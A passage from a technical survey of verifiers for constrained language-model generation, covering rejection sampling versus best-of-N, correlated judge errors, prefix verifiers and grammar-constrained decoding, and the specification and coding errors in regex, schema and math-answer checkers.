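| Very strict (B) | 5% | 0.005% | 1,000 | 99.1% | 198 |

Moving verifier A from a strict to a very strict threshold takes ten times as much compute and doesn't lower the violation rate. A's curve is a straight line between those thresholds, so raising the threshold removes valid outputs and violations in the same proportion. The same change cuts verifier B's violation rate from 8.3% to 0.9%.

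Even for B, the very strict threshold rejects 95% of valid outputs. If the highest scores go to one style of answer, users will see mostly that style.

The best threshold also depends on how many attempts the system can make. Iyengar's planning method, which uses a small labeled sample, selected no filter on SWE-bench Verified when the agent had one attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. Changing the generator can also require a new threshold. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than from the 8B version. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, that number fell to 9. A fixed set of pass-or-fail tests can't be adjusted this way because it has no threshold.

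### Rejection sampling and best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Developers often prefer it to rejection sampling because it uses a fixed amount of compute and can generate all its outputs at the same time. It returns an output even if every score is low, so by itself it is not guaranteed generation. The guarantee requires a threshold and a system that can abstain when no output meets it.

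Dorner and colleagues prove that, for concave ROC curves, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N on any one prompt for the same average number of draws. Suppose the verifier is perfect and each draw has a 10% chance of being valid (q = 0.1). Rejection sampling then needs ten draws on average and always returns a valid output. Best-of-10 also uses ten draws but finds a valid output only 65% of the time, because it keeps drawing after it has found one and stops at ten even if it has found none.

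With an imperfect verifier, the accuracy of best-of-N depends on the whole curve. Let ψ(x) be the probability that the verifier rejects a random output at the threshold where its false-accept rate is x. Then

accuracy of best-of-N = 1 − N(1−q) ∫ ψ(x)^(N−1) dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

The subtracted term is the probability that the highest-scoring output is a violation. Each of the N outputs is a violation with probability 1−q. If a share x of violations score higher than a given violation, the other N−1 outputs all score lower than it with probability ψ(x)^(N−1). Averaging over x gives the integral.

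If verifier A's curve is straight between the points in the table, best-of-18 is right 73% of the time. Rejection sampling is right 91.7% of the time with about the same average number of draws, and best-of-N reaches the same accuracy with 183 draws. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the curve is smooth near the origin, drawing more samples in best-of-N and raising the threshold in rejection sampling approach the same accuracy limit.

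### Why small tests do not predict the ceiling

A developer who tested verifiers A and B only up to an average of 18 draws could not tell them apart. Sampling with few draws uses lenient thresholds, near the top right of the curve, but the ceiling depends on the part near the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that even if the developer knows the accuracy of rejection sampling at every average number of draws up to some maximum, the eventual accuracy could still be as low as 0% or as high as 100%. If the curve is assumed to be concave, the eventual accuracy can't be lower than the accuracy already reached, but it could still be as high as 100% if accuracy is still rising at that maximum.

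Best-of-2 has accuracy q² + 2q(1−q)·(area), where q is the accuracy of a single sample and the area is the area under the verifier's ROC curve. For a given q, the area therefore determines how much a second sample helps, but two verifiers with the same area can still have very different ceilings.

A few violations are enough to bring the eventual accuracy down to 0% if they score higher than any valid output. The curve then starts out flat, and a strict enough threshold accepts only those violations. This is a case of overoptimization, where more selection by a proxy makes the true result worse. When outputs are either right or wrong, overoptimization can occur in best-of-N only if the curve is not concave.

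Dorner and colleagues checked their formulas with Qwen3 and Llama models on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH500. The verifier reasoned about each answer and scored it from 0 to 10, and the final score was the average of five such runs. They collected 1,000 answers to each of a few questions, and the predicted accuracies closely matched simulated sampling. The same answers supplied both the ROC curves and the simulations, so the match tested the mathematics more than it tested whether the formulas can forecast accuracy on new answers.

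The tests on the full benchmarks are better evidence about practice. With Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers, rejection sampling beat best-of-N at equal average compute, even though the researchers counted a question as wrong if 25 draws produced no accepted answer. The gap vanished as the number of samples grew. On GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter verifier and a 32-billion-parameter one gave the same accuracy at low compute, but their accuracies diverged as compute increased.

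In the experiments, many answers received the verifier's maximum score, so rejection sampling often stopped after a few draws even at the strictest possible threshold, which accepted only those answers. To simulate longer sampling, the researchers rejected some of them at random, which increases the number of draws but cannot improve accuracy.

### Is t − f a useful measure?

Youden's index, t − f, is another way to summarize a verifier. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) use it to analyze samplers that must stay close to the base model. They measure closeness by the average of p(y)/a(y) over outputs y drawn from the sampler's distribution p, and they require this average to be at most β. The average is exactly 1/s for the gold distribution g, so setting β below 1/s rules out ordinary rejection sampling.

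They compare each practical sampler with an ideal one that obeys the same limit and knows which outputs are valid. The practical sampler's shortfall in accuracy is

shortfall = D · (1 − α(t−f)),

where D is the ideal sampler's improvement over the base model, and α depends on q, s and β.

When β is small, the ideal sampler can improve only a little, and the gap between it and the practical sampler grows roughly with the square root of β. For larger β, the gap depends on whether the verifier accepts more outputs than are valid. If it accepts fewer (s < q), the ideal sampler reaches 100% accuracy first, and the gap then narrows somewhat as the practical sampler improves. If it accepts more (s > q), the practical sampler stops improving first and the gap keeps growing. Once β exceeds both 1/q and 1/s, the gap is constant.

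Guaranteed generation needs β to be at least 1/s. Below that value, the samplers that Mukherjee and colleagues propose stay close to the base model by returning some outputs that the verifier rejected. When β is above both 1/q and 1/s, D = 1−q and α = q/s, so the shortfall is

(1−q) · (1 − (q/s)(t−f)).

Since s − q(t−f) = f, this simplifies to (1−q)f/s, which is the violation rate v. For a given q, v again depends only on the ratio t/f, so someone choosing a verifier for guaranteed generation by its Youden's index, t − f, could easily pick the wrong one. A verifier with t = 95% and f = 5% has the same index as one with t = 90% and f = 0, but at q = 0.1 the first has a violation rate of 32% and the second has a rate of zero. Verifier A at its very strict threshold has an index of only about 0.05, yet 91.7% of what it accepts is valid.

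### Repeating the same check

A language model asked to judge the same output twice may answer differently. Taking the majority verdict from several runs reduces this random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes consistently. If the verifier is a deterministic program, it gives the same verdict every time, so repeating the check doesn't help.

Iyengar works out when majority voting helps. Each output has some probability of passing a single call. As the number of calls grows, the majority accepts nearly every output whose probability is above one half and rejects nearly every output below it. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates for one call, and T_k and F_k the rates for a majority of k calls. Voting lowers the ceiling exactly when

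F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁,

that is, when false accepts grow by a larger factor than true accepts.

For example, suppose every valid output passes a call with probability 90%. Half of the violations are more plausible and pass with probability 70%, while the other half pass with probability 10%. One call has t = 90% and f = 40%. With a majority vote over many calls, t rises to 100%, but f rises to 50% because all of the more plausible violations are accepted. At q = 0.5, the share of accepted outputs that are valid falls from 69% to 67%. If the more plausible violations passed a single call only 40% of the time, the majority vote would reject all violations and the share would rise to 100%.

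Both effects appear in real data. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to two benchmarks, MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The analysis treated each call as a random choice among the eight judges and compared one call with a majority of nine.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | multiplied by 1.052 | multiplied by 0.75 |
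| Acceptance of correct answers | multiplied by 1.026 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Questions where the ceiling changed as stated | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
| Average ceiling across questions | 71.8% to 71.7% | 56.9% to 63.8% |

On MATH-500, the extra calls barely changed the number of correct answers delivered. On GPQA, they added 4.8 percentage points when the system had 64 candidate answers. The calls also use compute that could go to new answers. When a call took as much compute as a new answer, always making nine calls did worse than the best split of compute between calls and new answers, by 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA.

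The MATH-500 result occurred because a third of the 11,015 wrong answers each received accept votes from at least six of the eight judges. Even a rule that required six votes would therefore have a false-accept rate of about a third, and could cut the odds of a violation by at most a factor of three.

### Requiring two verifiers to agree

Suppose a designer has two verifiers, each with f = 5%, and delivers an output only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, both accept a violation 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the time. If the second verifier accepts half of the violations that the first accepts, the combined rate is 2.5%, ten times as high.

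The second verifier also rejects some valid outputs. If each has t = 95% and their false rejections are independent, the combined t is about 90%. With q = 0.1, one verifier gives a violation rate of 32%. Two verifiers with independent errors reduce it to 2.4%, while two that share half their false accepts reduce it only to 20%.

Adding more verifiers cannot remove errors that all of them share. If 1% of violations pass every available verifier, f cannot fall below 1%, no matter how many of them the designer uses. At q = 0.1, at least 8.3% of delivered outputs would then be violations.

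### Evidence that combining verifiers helps

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose one. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks.

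| How the system chose its answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 68.4% |
| Equal-weight average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Averaging ten reward models equally barely helped. Weaver gives more weight to better verifiers, and individual verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. Finding good weights normally requires many labeled answers, but Weaver estimates them mainly from how often each pair of verifiers agrees. It first turns each score into a yes or no and drops the worst verifiers. It then looks for the verifier accuracies that best explain the observed agreement, using a few labeled questions to estimate how often answers are correct.

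This estimate assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct. This is not entirely true, but the weights can still be useful. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that combining verifiers improved on the best single verifier by up to 8.5%. The gains shrank as they added more verifiers, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

Weaver also works better in some settings than in others. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, compared with 42.9% for the first answer. Iyengar applied Weaver's released scores to a larger set of GPQA questions with an older generator and found about 43% accuracy, lower than the 46–49% from a single judge call. On MATH-500, Weaver's scores gave 86–93%, well above the judges' 81%. The two GPQA tests used different question sets and generators, so their results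 don't directly contradict each other, but a developer would have to test Weaver on the intended task.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, got smaller gains from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it to compare attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, which an agent carries out on the command line. They averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each, instead of taking the most likely one. The resulting score is continuous, so a designer has more thresholds to choose from and avoids the ties for the top score that Dorner and colleagues encountered.

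Kwok and colleagues measured how often a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised this from 74.7% to 77.5%. In a separate test, three narrower questions (about the task's specification, the output and signs of errors) gave 75.2–76.4% individually and 78.3% together. They note that averaging reduces random variation but doesn't change bias.

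They then used the method to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect choices would have given 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts by different models, the rate rose from 76.1% to 78.2%, against a possible 84.4%. These improvements are useful for an agent, but the comparison scores measure the area under the ROC curve within tasks, not the slope near the origin, which a designer would need to promise a low violation rate.

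### How much judges' errors overlap

Using judges from different companies is an obvious way to look for independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people.

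Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of each pair of judges. In the example with two verifiers at f = 5%, sharing half of the false accepts corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, so the example is not extreme.

Correlation limits what voting can do. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives, if N voters are each right with probability p and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the share who are right is

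p(1−p)(1 + (N−1)ρ) / N.

If voters are independent, the variance of their average vote shrinks to zero as N grows. If their votes have a positive correlation ρ, it approaches p(1−p)ρ instead. N correlated voters give the same variance as N/(1+(N−1)ρ) independent ones. Nine judges with ρ = 0.39 are therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

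The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentence pairs and a test of preferences between responses, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but picking that judge in advance would require labeled data. With one exception, more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. The exception was an unstable method that closed 21% on one dataset and did worse than simple voting on another.

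The nine judges were right on 90.9% of the 319 items where they all agreed, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Requiring unanimity therefore works like a strict threshold, improving accuracy but leaving the system without an answer for two-thirds of items. The 9.1% error rate on unanimous items is still far above the 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges.

These sentence pairs were unusually difficult, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. The study covers classification and preferences, so the correlations could differ for judging code or long documents.

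Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs of models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Methods that model the correlations directly have had mixed results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites one study in which such a method helped, as well as Kohli's finding of little improvement.

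## What changes when unfinished text is checked?

If a model makes a mistake in the third token of a 500-token text that no continuation can fix, rejection sampling still generates the other 497 tokens before it throws the text away. A prefix verifier, also called a process verifier, checks the text as the model writes it. An exact prefix verifier accepts a prefix (the text so far) if at least one continuation would pass the finished-text verifier b, and rejects it otherwise.

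Tokenwise rejection sampling applies this check at every step. It draws a token, keeps it if the prefix verifier accepts the result, and otherwise draws another for the same position. Botta, Li and colleagues give an extreme example of the savings in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. A model writes D binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the only acceptable string is all zeros. Ordinary rejection sampling needs an average of 2^D attempts of D tokens each, or 2^D·D tokens. With an exact prefix verifier, each position takes two draws on average, so the average total is 2D tokens. For D = 20, that is 40 tokens instead of about 21 million.

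The savings depend on the model as well as the verifier. In another example, the acceptable strings have an even number of ones. The model draws all but the last digit at random, then chooses the last digit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret sequence. An exact prefix verifier accepts every unfinished string because each can still be completed acceptably, but the model almost never writes that completion. Finding the secret sequence takes on the order of 2^(D−1) calls to the model, even with the prefix verifier.

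### Going back more than one token

Botta and colleagues therefore let the sampler backtrack. When the verifier rejects a prefix, the sampler replaces the last B tokens with the model's most probable choices and continues. It can do this up to Q times per text.

They tested the method on a small model they had trained to write balanced strings of 32 brackets, where "[()]" counts as balanced but "([)]" does not. The training strings had mostly round brackets, while the test prompts had mostly square ones. The verifier was a single linear layer that read the model's internal representation of the prefix. After training on 792 examples, it classified about 93% of held-out examples correctly. On 10,000 new prompts, backtracking with Q = 4 and B = 4 reduced wrong completions from 462 to 200. When the sampler already excluded improbable tokens, backtracking reduced them from 240 to 179.

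They also collected prefixes after which the model had chosen a wrong next token. The model succeeded 33% of the time when it continued from these prefixes. Deleting one token first raised this to 37%, and deleting eight raised it to 79%. All of these prefixes could still be completed correctly, so an exact prefix verifier would have accepted them. But the model handled them badly, and deleting more tokens gave it a chance to reach a more familiar prefix.

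This method does not provide guaranteed generation, because the sampler stops checking once it has used its Q backtracks. The researchers analyzed 225 remaining mistakes, and all of them came after that point.

In a more realistic test, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Backtracking raised the share of correct, distinct test cases from 66.0% (standard error about 4 points) to 71.4%. Replacing the trained verifier with an exact one written by hand gave 71.9%, so a more accurate verifier would have helped little.

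### Grammars

For some constraints, such as formal grammars, an exact prefix verifier takes little compute. A formal grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are allowed, such as all valid JSON objects (JSON is a common format for structured data). A suitable parser reads a string from left to right and immediately detects when no valid completion is left. In grammar-constrained decoding, the system uses a parser to find every forbidden next token before the model draws one. It sets the probabilities of those tokens to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the others to sum to one, so it never has to reject a draw.

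According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), the main difficulty is that a model's tokens don't match a grammar's symbols. One token may contain half a keyword or several punctuation marks. Running the parser on each of tens of thousands of tokens would take seconds per step, so practical systems do much of the work in advance, and some of their shortcuts have introduced errors.

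In *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean to prove that one such system, GreatGramma, allows exactly the tokens that leave a valid completion possible. While writing the proof, they found and fixed an error in the published version that could let a text end partway through a symbol. The proof assumes that whitespace can separate any two symbols without changing the meaning, which may not hold for languages such as Python.

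### How masking distorts the distribution

Masking with an exact prefix verifier ensures that every finished text passes b, but it generally doesn't sample from the gold distribution g. Suppose a user asks for an American city other than New York, and the verifier rejects only the text "New York". The model's first token is "New" or "San", with equal probability. After "New" it writes "York" 98% of the time and "Delhi" 2%. After "San" it writes "Francisco" or "Diego" equally often.

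| Text | Base model | Gold distribution | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| New Delhi | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| San Francisco | 25% | 49% | 25% |
| San Diego | 25% | 49% | 25% |

Both first tokens have an acceptable completion, so the mask allows both, and half of the texts begin with "New". The mask then removes "York", leaving only "Delhi". Rejection sampling would instead discard most of the texts that begin with "New" and start again.

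New Delhi passes the verifier but is not an American city. With rejection sampling, 2% of delivered texts violate the requirement, as the formula for v predicts, compared with 50% when the same verifier is used for masking. The formula assumes that the system filters finished texts from the base model, so it doesn't apply to masking. With other probabilities, masking could instead lower the violation rate.

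In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string beginning with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because whenever the model started with 0 it had to write 00000.

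### Correcting the distortion

Let c(x) be the probability that the base model, continuing from the prefix x, produces a text that the verifier accepts. To sample from g one token at a time, the system must draw each next token y with probability proportional to

a(y | x) · c(xy),

where a(y | x) is the model's probability for y after x, and xy is the extended prefix. Masking replaces every positive value of c with 1. In the example, c("New") is 0.02 and c("San") is 1. Using these values, the system would choose "New" 2% of the time, as g requires.

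Computing c exactly requires summing over all possible continuations, which is usually impractical. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates c from earlier samples. It starts with c = 1 for every prefix the grammar allows, so its first sample is the same as with masking. It then works backward through that sample, setting c to zero for forbidden tokens and recalculating c for each prefix as the average of c over its possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. In the city example, sampling "New Delhi" once corrects c("New") to 0.02, and every later draw follows g.

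Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them, but convergence can be slow. When they drew 2,000 samples per problem from the model Mistral-7B, the distribution barely improved on some problems. ASAp converged quickly on one programming problem and produced 1,588 correct samples, compared with 12 for masking. On another, it converged slowly and produced only 69, compared with 363 for masking. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* keeps a similar record of forbidden continuations but uses it in rejection sampling, so its samples follow g from the start.

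Sequential Monte Carlo instead generates several texts at once, each with a weight. At each step, the system adds a token that the mask allows to every text and multiplies the text's weight by the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. A text beginning with "New" would have its weight multiplied by 0.02 at the second token. From time to time, the system redraws the set of texts in proportion to their weights, which mostly drops those with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. With enough texts, the result approaches g.

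In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) used ten texts at a time. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote database queries, adding the weights raised accuracy from 55.9% with masking alone to 59.7%. The researchers call the gains from this correction modest and suggest that the distortion may be milder for such tasks than for ordinary prose.

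### When an exact prefix verifier is impractical

When a verifier checks a prefix, it has to decide whether any acceptable completion exists, which can be much harder than checking a finished text. Suppose a text is a series of yes-or-no choices about whether to include each number in a list, and it is acceptable if the included numbers add up to a target. Checking a finished text takes simple addition. But if the numbers are 3, 5, 9 and 14 and the target is 17, a prefix that leaves out the 3 has no acceptable completion, because no combination of 5, 9 and 14 adds up to 17. Finding this out means searching the combinations, and for long lists of large numbers, no known method is always fast.

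This is a version of the knapsack problem, which Botta and colleagues use to prove that generation can be NP-hard. An exact prefix verifier would make generation easy, because trying both choices at each position takes at most 2D checks. The prefix verifier must therefore be hard to compute too. Theorem 1 of the GUARD paper relies on the same difficulty, since accepting a formula as a prefix would mean deciding whether it has a solution.

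Developers can use an approximate prefix verifier instead, but they have to choose which errors to allow. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) notes that if a checker accepts more than the intended language, every valid program stays reachable, but invalid ones can get through. Such a checker can also lead the sampler into dead ends. A checker that accepts less than the intended language blocks invalid programs but makes some valid ones unreachable.

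### How errors compound

When developers can't write an adequate prefix verifier, they can train one, as Botta and colleagues did. But a trained verifier makes mistakes, and checking every step gives it many chances to make them. Suppose it wrongly rejects a good prefix 0.1% of the time, independently at each step. A good output of 1,000 steps then passes every check with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A finished-text verifier with the same error rate, which checks once, would reject one good output in a thousand. To keep 95% of good 1,000-step outputs, the prefix verifier's error rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

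If the sampler redraws only the last token after a rejection, the user still gets an answer, but it can't be any of the 63% of good outputs that the verifier blocks. That share would be smaller if the verifier's errors tended to fall on the same outputs.

Repeated checks also give the verifier more chances to catch a violation that is visible early than one in the last token, which is checked only once. The extra checks don't help if the verifier makes the same mistake each time.

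*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies prefix verifiers that return a score V(x), an estimate of c(x), instead of a yes or no. Small errors in these scores can also add up. In a version of the paper's example, a model writes the letters X, Y and Z with equal probability, and a text is acceptable if it contains no Z. The scores are correct except that they are 10% too high after every X. A sampler that uses V in place of c then chooses X 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. All of its outputs are acceptable, but the total variation distance between their distribution and g is about 0.19 for texts of 100 letters and 0.98 for texts of 10,000.

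In another example, the scores are accurate but arrive one token late. The sampler can't use them to choose the next token, so it follows the base model. They do show whether the previous token was a mistake, which is useful if the sampler can go back.

### Backtracking at random

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, moves among prefixes by adding a token or deleting the last one. At each step it does nothing with probability one half, which helps the process settle into a stable distribution. Otherwise it chooses among the possible moves in proportion to their weights. Adding the token y to the prefix x has weight a(y | x)·V(xy), and deleting the last token of x has weight V(x).

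In the city example, suppose V is just the mask, which gives every allowed prefix a score of 1. After "New", adding "Delhi" has weight 0.02 and deleting "New" has weight 1, so when VGB moves, it deletes "New" 98% of the time.

We can see why this corrects the distortion by linking each prefix to each of its one-token extensions. The link from x to xy has weight a(xy)·V(xy), where a(xy) is the probability that the model's text begins with xy. In the long run, VGB visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished text y has only one link. If V equals the verifier b on finished texts, that link has weight a(y)b(y), so VGB visits finished texts in the proportions of g. Errors in the scores of unfinished texts affect how long VGB takes to reach these proportions, but don't change them.

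The main theorem assumes that V equals b on finished texts and is within a factor of 1+ε of c on every unfinished prefix. For texts of length H, VGB runs for roughly H²(1+ε)⁴·log(1/δ) steps and ends with a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1+ε)H). The distribution of these finished texts is within total variation distance δ of g. If the text is unfinished, the system runs VGB again, which brings the total to about H³ steps. A refinement reduces this to about H², or a million steps for a text of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary rejection sampling can take exponentially many steps.

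The condition on V requires a score of zero for every prefix with no acceptable completion and a positive score for every other prefix. Deciding whether a prefix has an acceptable completion can be NP-hard. Scoring a good prefix zero violates the condition for every ε, so the theorem doesn't cover the false rejections in the 37% example. VGB would never enter a prefix scored zero, so backtracking could not recover its completions.

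A second theorem requires the scores to be accurate only on average, over prefixes of texts drawn from g, and doesn't assume an exact check at the end. Its guarantee is much weaker. With H = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, it ensures only that texts making up 90% of g's probability are at most about 58,000 times less likely in the output than under g, which puts no useful limit on the violation rate.

In experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped VGB as soon as it reached a finished text. This saves time but brings back some of the bias. In the city example, "New Delhi" would appear 3.8% of the time instead of 2%. On the three-letter task with trained scores, VGB still came closer to g than tokenwise sampling did, and its advantage grew with length. When the small model Qwen-2.5-0.5B generated Python test cases, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, with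 little change in two other measures of variety. When the letter "e" was forbidden, VGB also produced more coherent sentences than masking did, as rated by GPT-4o-mini. Most of these gains required extra computation.

### When finished text still needs a check

If an exact prefix verifier lets the model stop only when the text is complete, every text the model finishes passes b. Running b again only protects against bugs such as the one Bhat and colleagues found. A text cut off by a length limit may fail b, because the prefix verifier only guarantees that the text can still be completed. If it does fail, the system has to continue it or discard it.

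With an approximate or trained prefix verifier, the guarantee depends on the final check. If that check is sound, the prefix verifier's mistakes slow generation and reduce the variety of outputs, but the user never receives an output that violates the constraint.

If the final verifier also makes mistakes, the formula for v still applies, but q, t and f must describe the texts that the guided sampler produces. Checking prefixes can raise q, which lowers the violation rate, but it can also raise f, because a sampler guided toward texts that b accepts will produce violations that b accepts. In the city example with masking, every finished text passes the check for "New York", so t and f are both 1, and running that check again leaves v at 50%. A separate check that the city is in the United States would remove New Delhi.

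## When a constraint is written as a program, what can still go wrong?

In the city example, the program that rejected "New York" and accepted "New Delhi" had no bug, but its author had left out part of what the user wanted. A developer turns a requirement into a program by first choosing a specification, which states exactly which outputs to accept, and then writing code to test for it. A specification error is a difference between the requirement and the specification, while a coding error is a difference between the specification and what the code does. Either can raise the false-accept rate f or lower the true-accept rate t, but checking the code against its specification reveals only coding errors.

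### One requirement, five replies

Suppose a reply must give no phone number. A developer in the United States might specify that it must not contain ten digits in groups of three, three and four, with a hyphen, a dot, a space or nothing between the groups. The code then rejects any reply that matches this regular expression (a compact notation for patterns in text):

`\b\d{3}[ -.]?\d{3}[ -.]?\d{4}\b`

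Here `\d{3}` stands for three digits, the square brackets list the allowed separators, the question mark makes the separator optional, and `\b` matches only at the edge of a word or number.

| The reply contains | Is it a phone number? | Does the specification forbid it? | Does the code reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202-555-0143 | yes | yes | yes |
| two oh two, five five five, oh one four three | yes | no | no |
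| order number 4155550126 | no | yes | yes |
| +12025550143 | yes | yes | no |
| mix 250+250+1000 ml | no | no | yes |

The pattern misses the spelled-out phone number and matches the order number, and both are specification errors. The last two rows are coding errors. The pattern doesn't match +12025550143 because there is no word boundary between the country code 1 and the 2 that follows it. The recipe fails because a hyphen between two characters in square brackets denotes a range, so the brackets allow all 15 ASCII characters from the space to the dot, including the plus sign. A quick test with hyphens, dots and spaces would not reveal this error.

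Fixing the code to match its specification can make the verifier worse. If the shop's order numbers begin with a letter, as in A4155550126, the code accepts them because there is no word boundary between the A and the 4. Accepting them departs from the specification but meets the requirement, so the corrected code would wrongly reject them.

A better specification would help with foreign formats and spelled-out digits, but 4155550126 could be a phone number or an order number, and no rule based only on the digits can get both cases right. Rejecting every reply that contains a digit or a number word would bring f close to zero but would block correct answers about orders, as the digit filter did earlier.

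### String rules, schemas and instruction checks

A regular expression checks only whether a text's characters match a pattern, and even a short pattern can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces a fix to the username rule in Django, a widely used web framework. The old pattern used a dollar sign to mark the end of the name, but in Python a dollar sign also matches just before a final line break, so the rule accepted usernames that ended in a line break.

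A schema describes the structure of data. For example, it can require a JSON object to have a text field called "reply" and a whole-number field called "order". A system can often enforce a schema while the model writes, as it does with a grammar. Output that satisfies the schema has fields with the right names and types, but their contents may still be false or prohibited. Leaving out a field for phone numbers doesn't stop the model from putting a phone number in "reply". JSON Schema, the usual standard, also allows fields the schema doesn't mention unless the developer forbids them.

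Instruction-following checks are short programs that test whether a reply follows an instruction such as "write more than 400 words". Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 25 types of these instructions in IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts. Many false rejections come from formatting. If an email has to end with a particular sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, an exact match fails because of the asterisks that mark bold text. IFEval therefore also reports a looser score, which counts a reply as correct if it passes after the program removes the asterisks, the first line or the last line. This looser score creates false accepts. For example, a reply that must contain no commas passes if its only comma is in the first line.

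IFBench, a 2025 successor, added 58 harder constraints that programs can check. These programs can check the instruction itself very accurately, but the instruction is usually a small part of what the user wants. For example, a letter that repeats one sentence until it reaches 400 words passes the length check.

### Answer checkers

For mathematics questions, a checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. If the checker accepts the answer, the two are equal under its rules, but the model's reasoning may still be invalid, and the reference may be wrong. Because someone must supply the reference answer in advance, developers use these checkers more to train and test models than to filter replies to users.

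Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on one model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. At least 99% of the accepted answers were correct (this is the precision, 1−v). Average recall, the true-accept rate t, ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. The checkers rejected 45° where the reference was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference used combination notation for the same quantity. On general-science questions, t fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. It was also lower for stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complex questions that only those models can solve.

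The high precision partly reflects how many of the answers to these questions are correct. If half of the answers are correct, a checker with t = 0.93 and 99% precision has an f of about 0.9%. If only a tenth were correct, a checker with the same t and f would be wrong about roughly 8% of the answers it accepted.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, traced the causes of false rejections by rewriting 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning. Any rejection of a rewrite was therefore a mistake, and nobody had to judge individual cases. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Most failures had little to do with mathematics. In the Math-Verify library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation, such as a period after the answer, caused 93.0% of them. Another configuration of the same library gave a different verdict on 49.9% of the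 pairs of reference answers and rewrites.

The default configuration accepted 79.9% of the rewrites Xin used to test what can go wrong. Huang and colleagues measured how often verification went wrong on one model's outputs, and found an average t of 0.93 for Math-Verify. The results are compatible because models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often.

Xin also found false accepts. One checker treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%. Among the answers it judged that were off by one, it rejected all those with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all those with a reference of 10,000 or more. The code worked as its author intended, but the tolerance is sensible for measurements and wrong for counts, so this is a specification error.

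Huang and colleagues tried to recover false rejections by having a small language model recheck every rejected answer. On the hardest dataset, this raised t from 0.877 to 0.903, but it also raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 1.2% to 4.6%.

### Test suites

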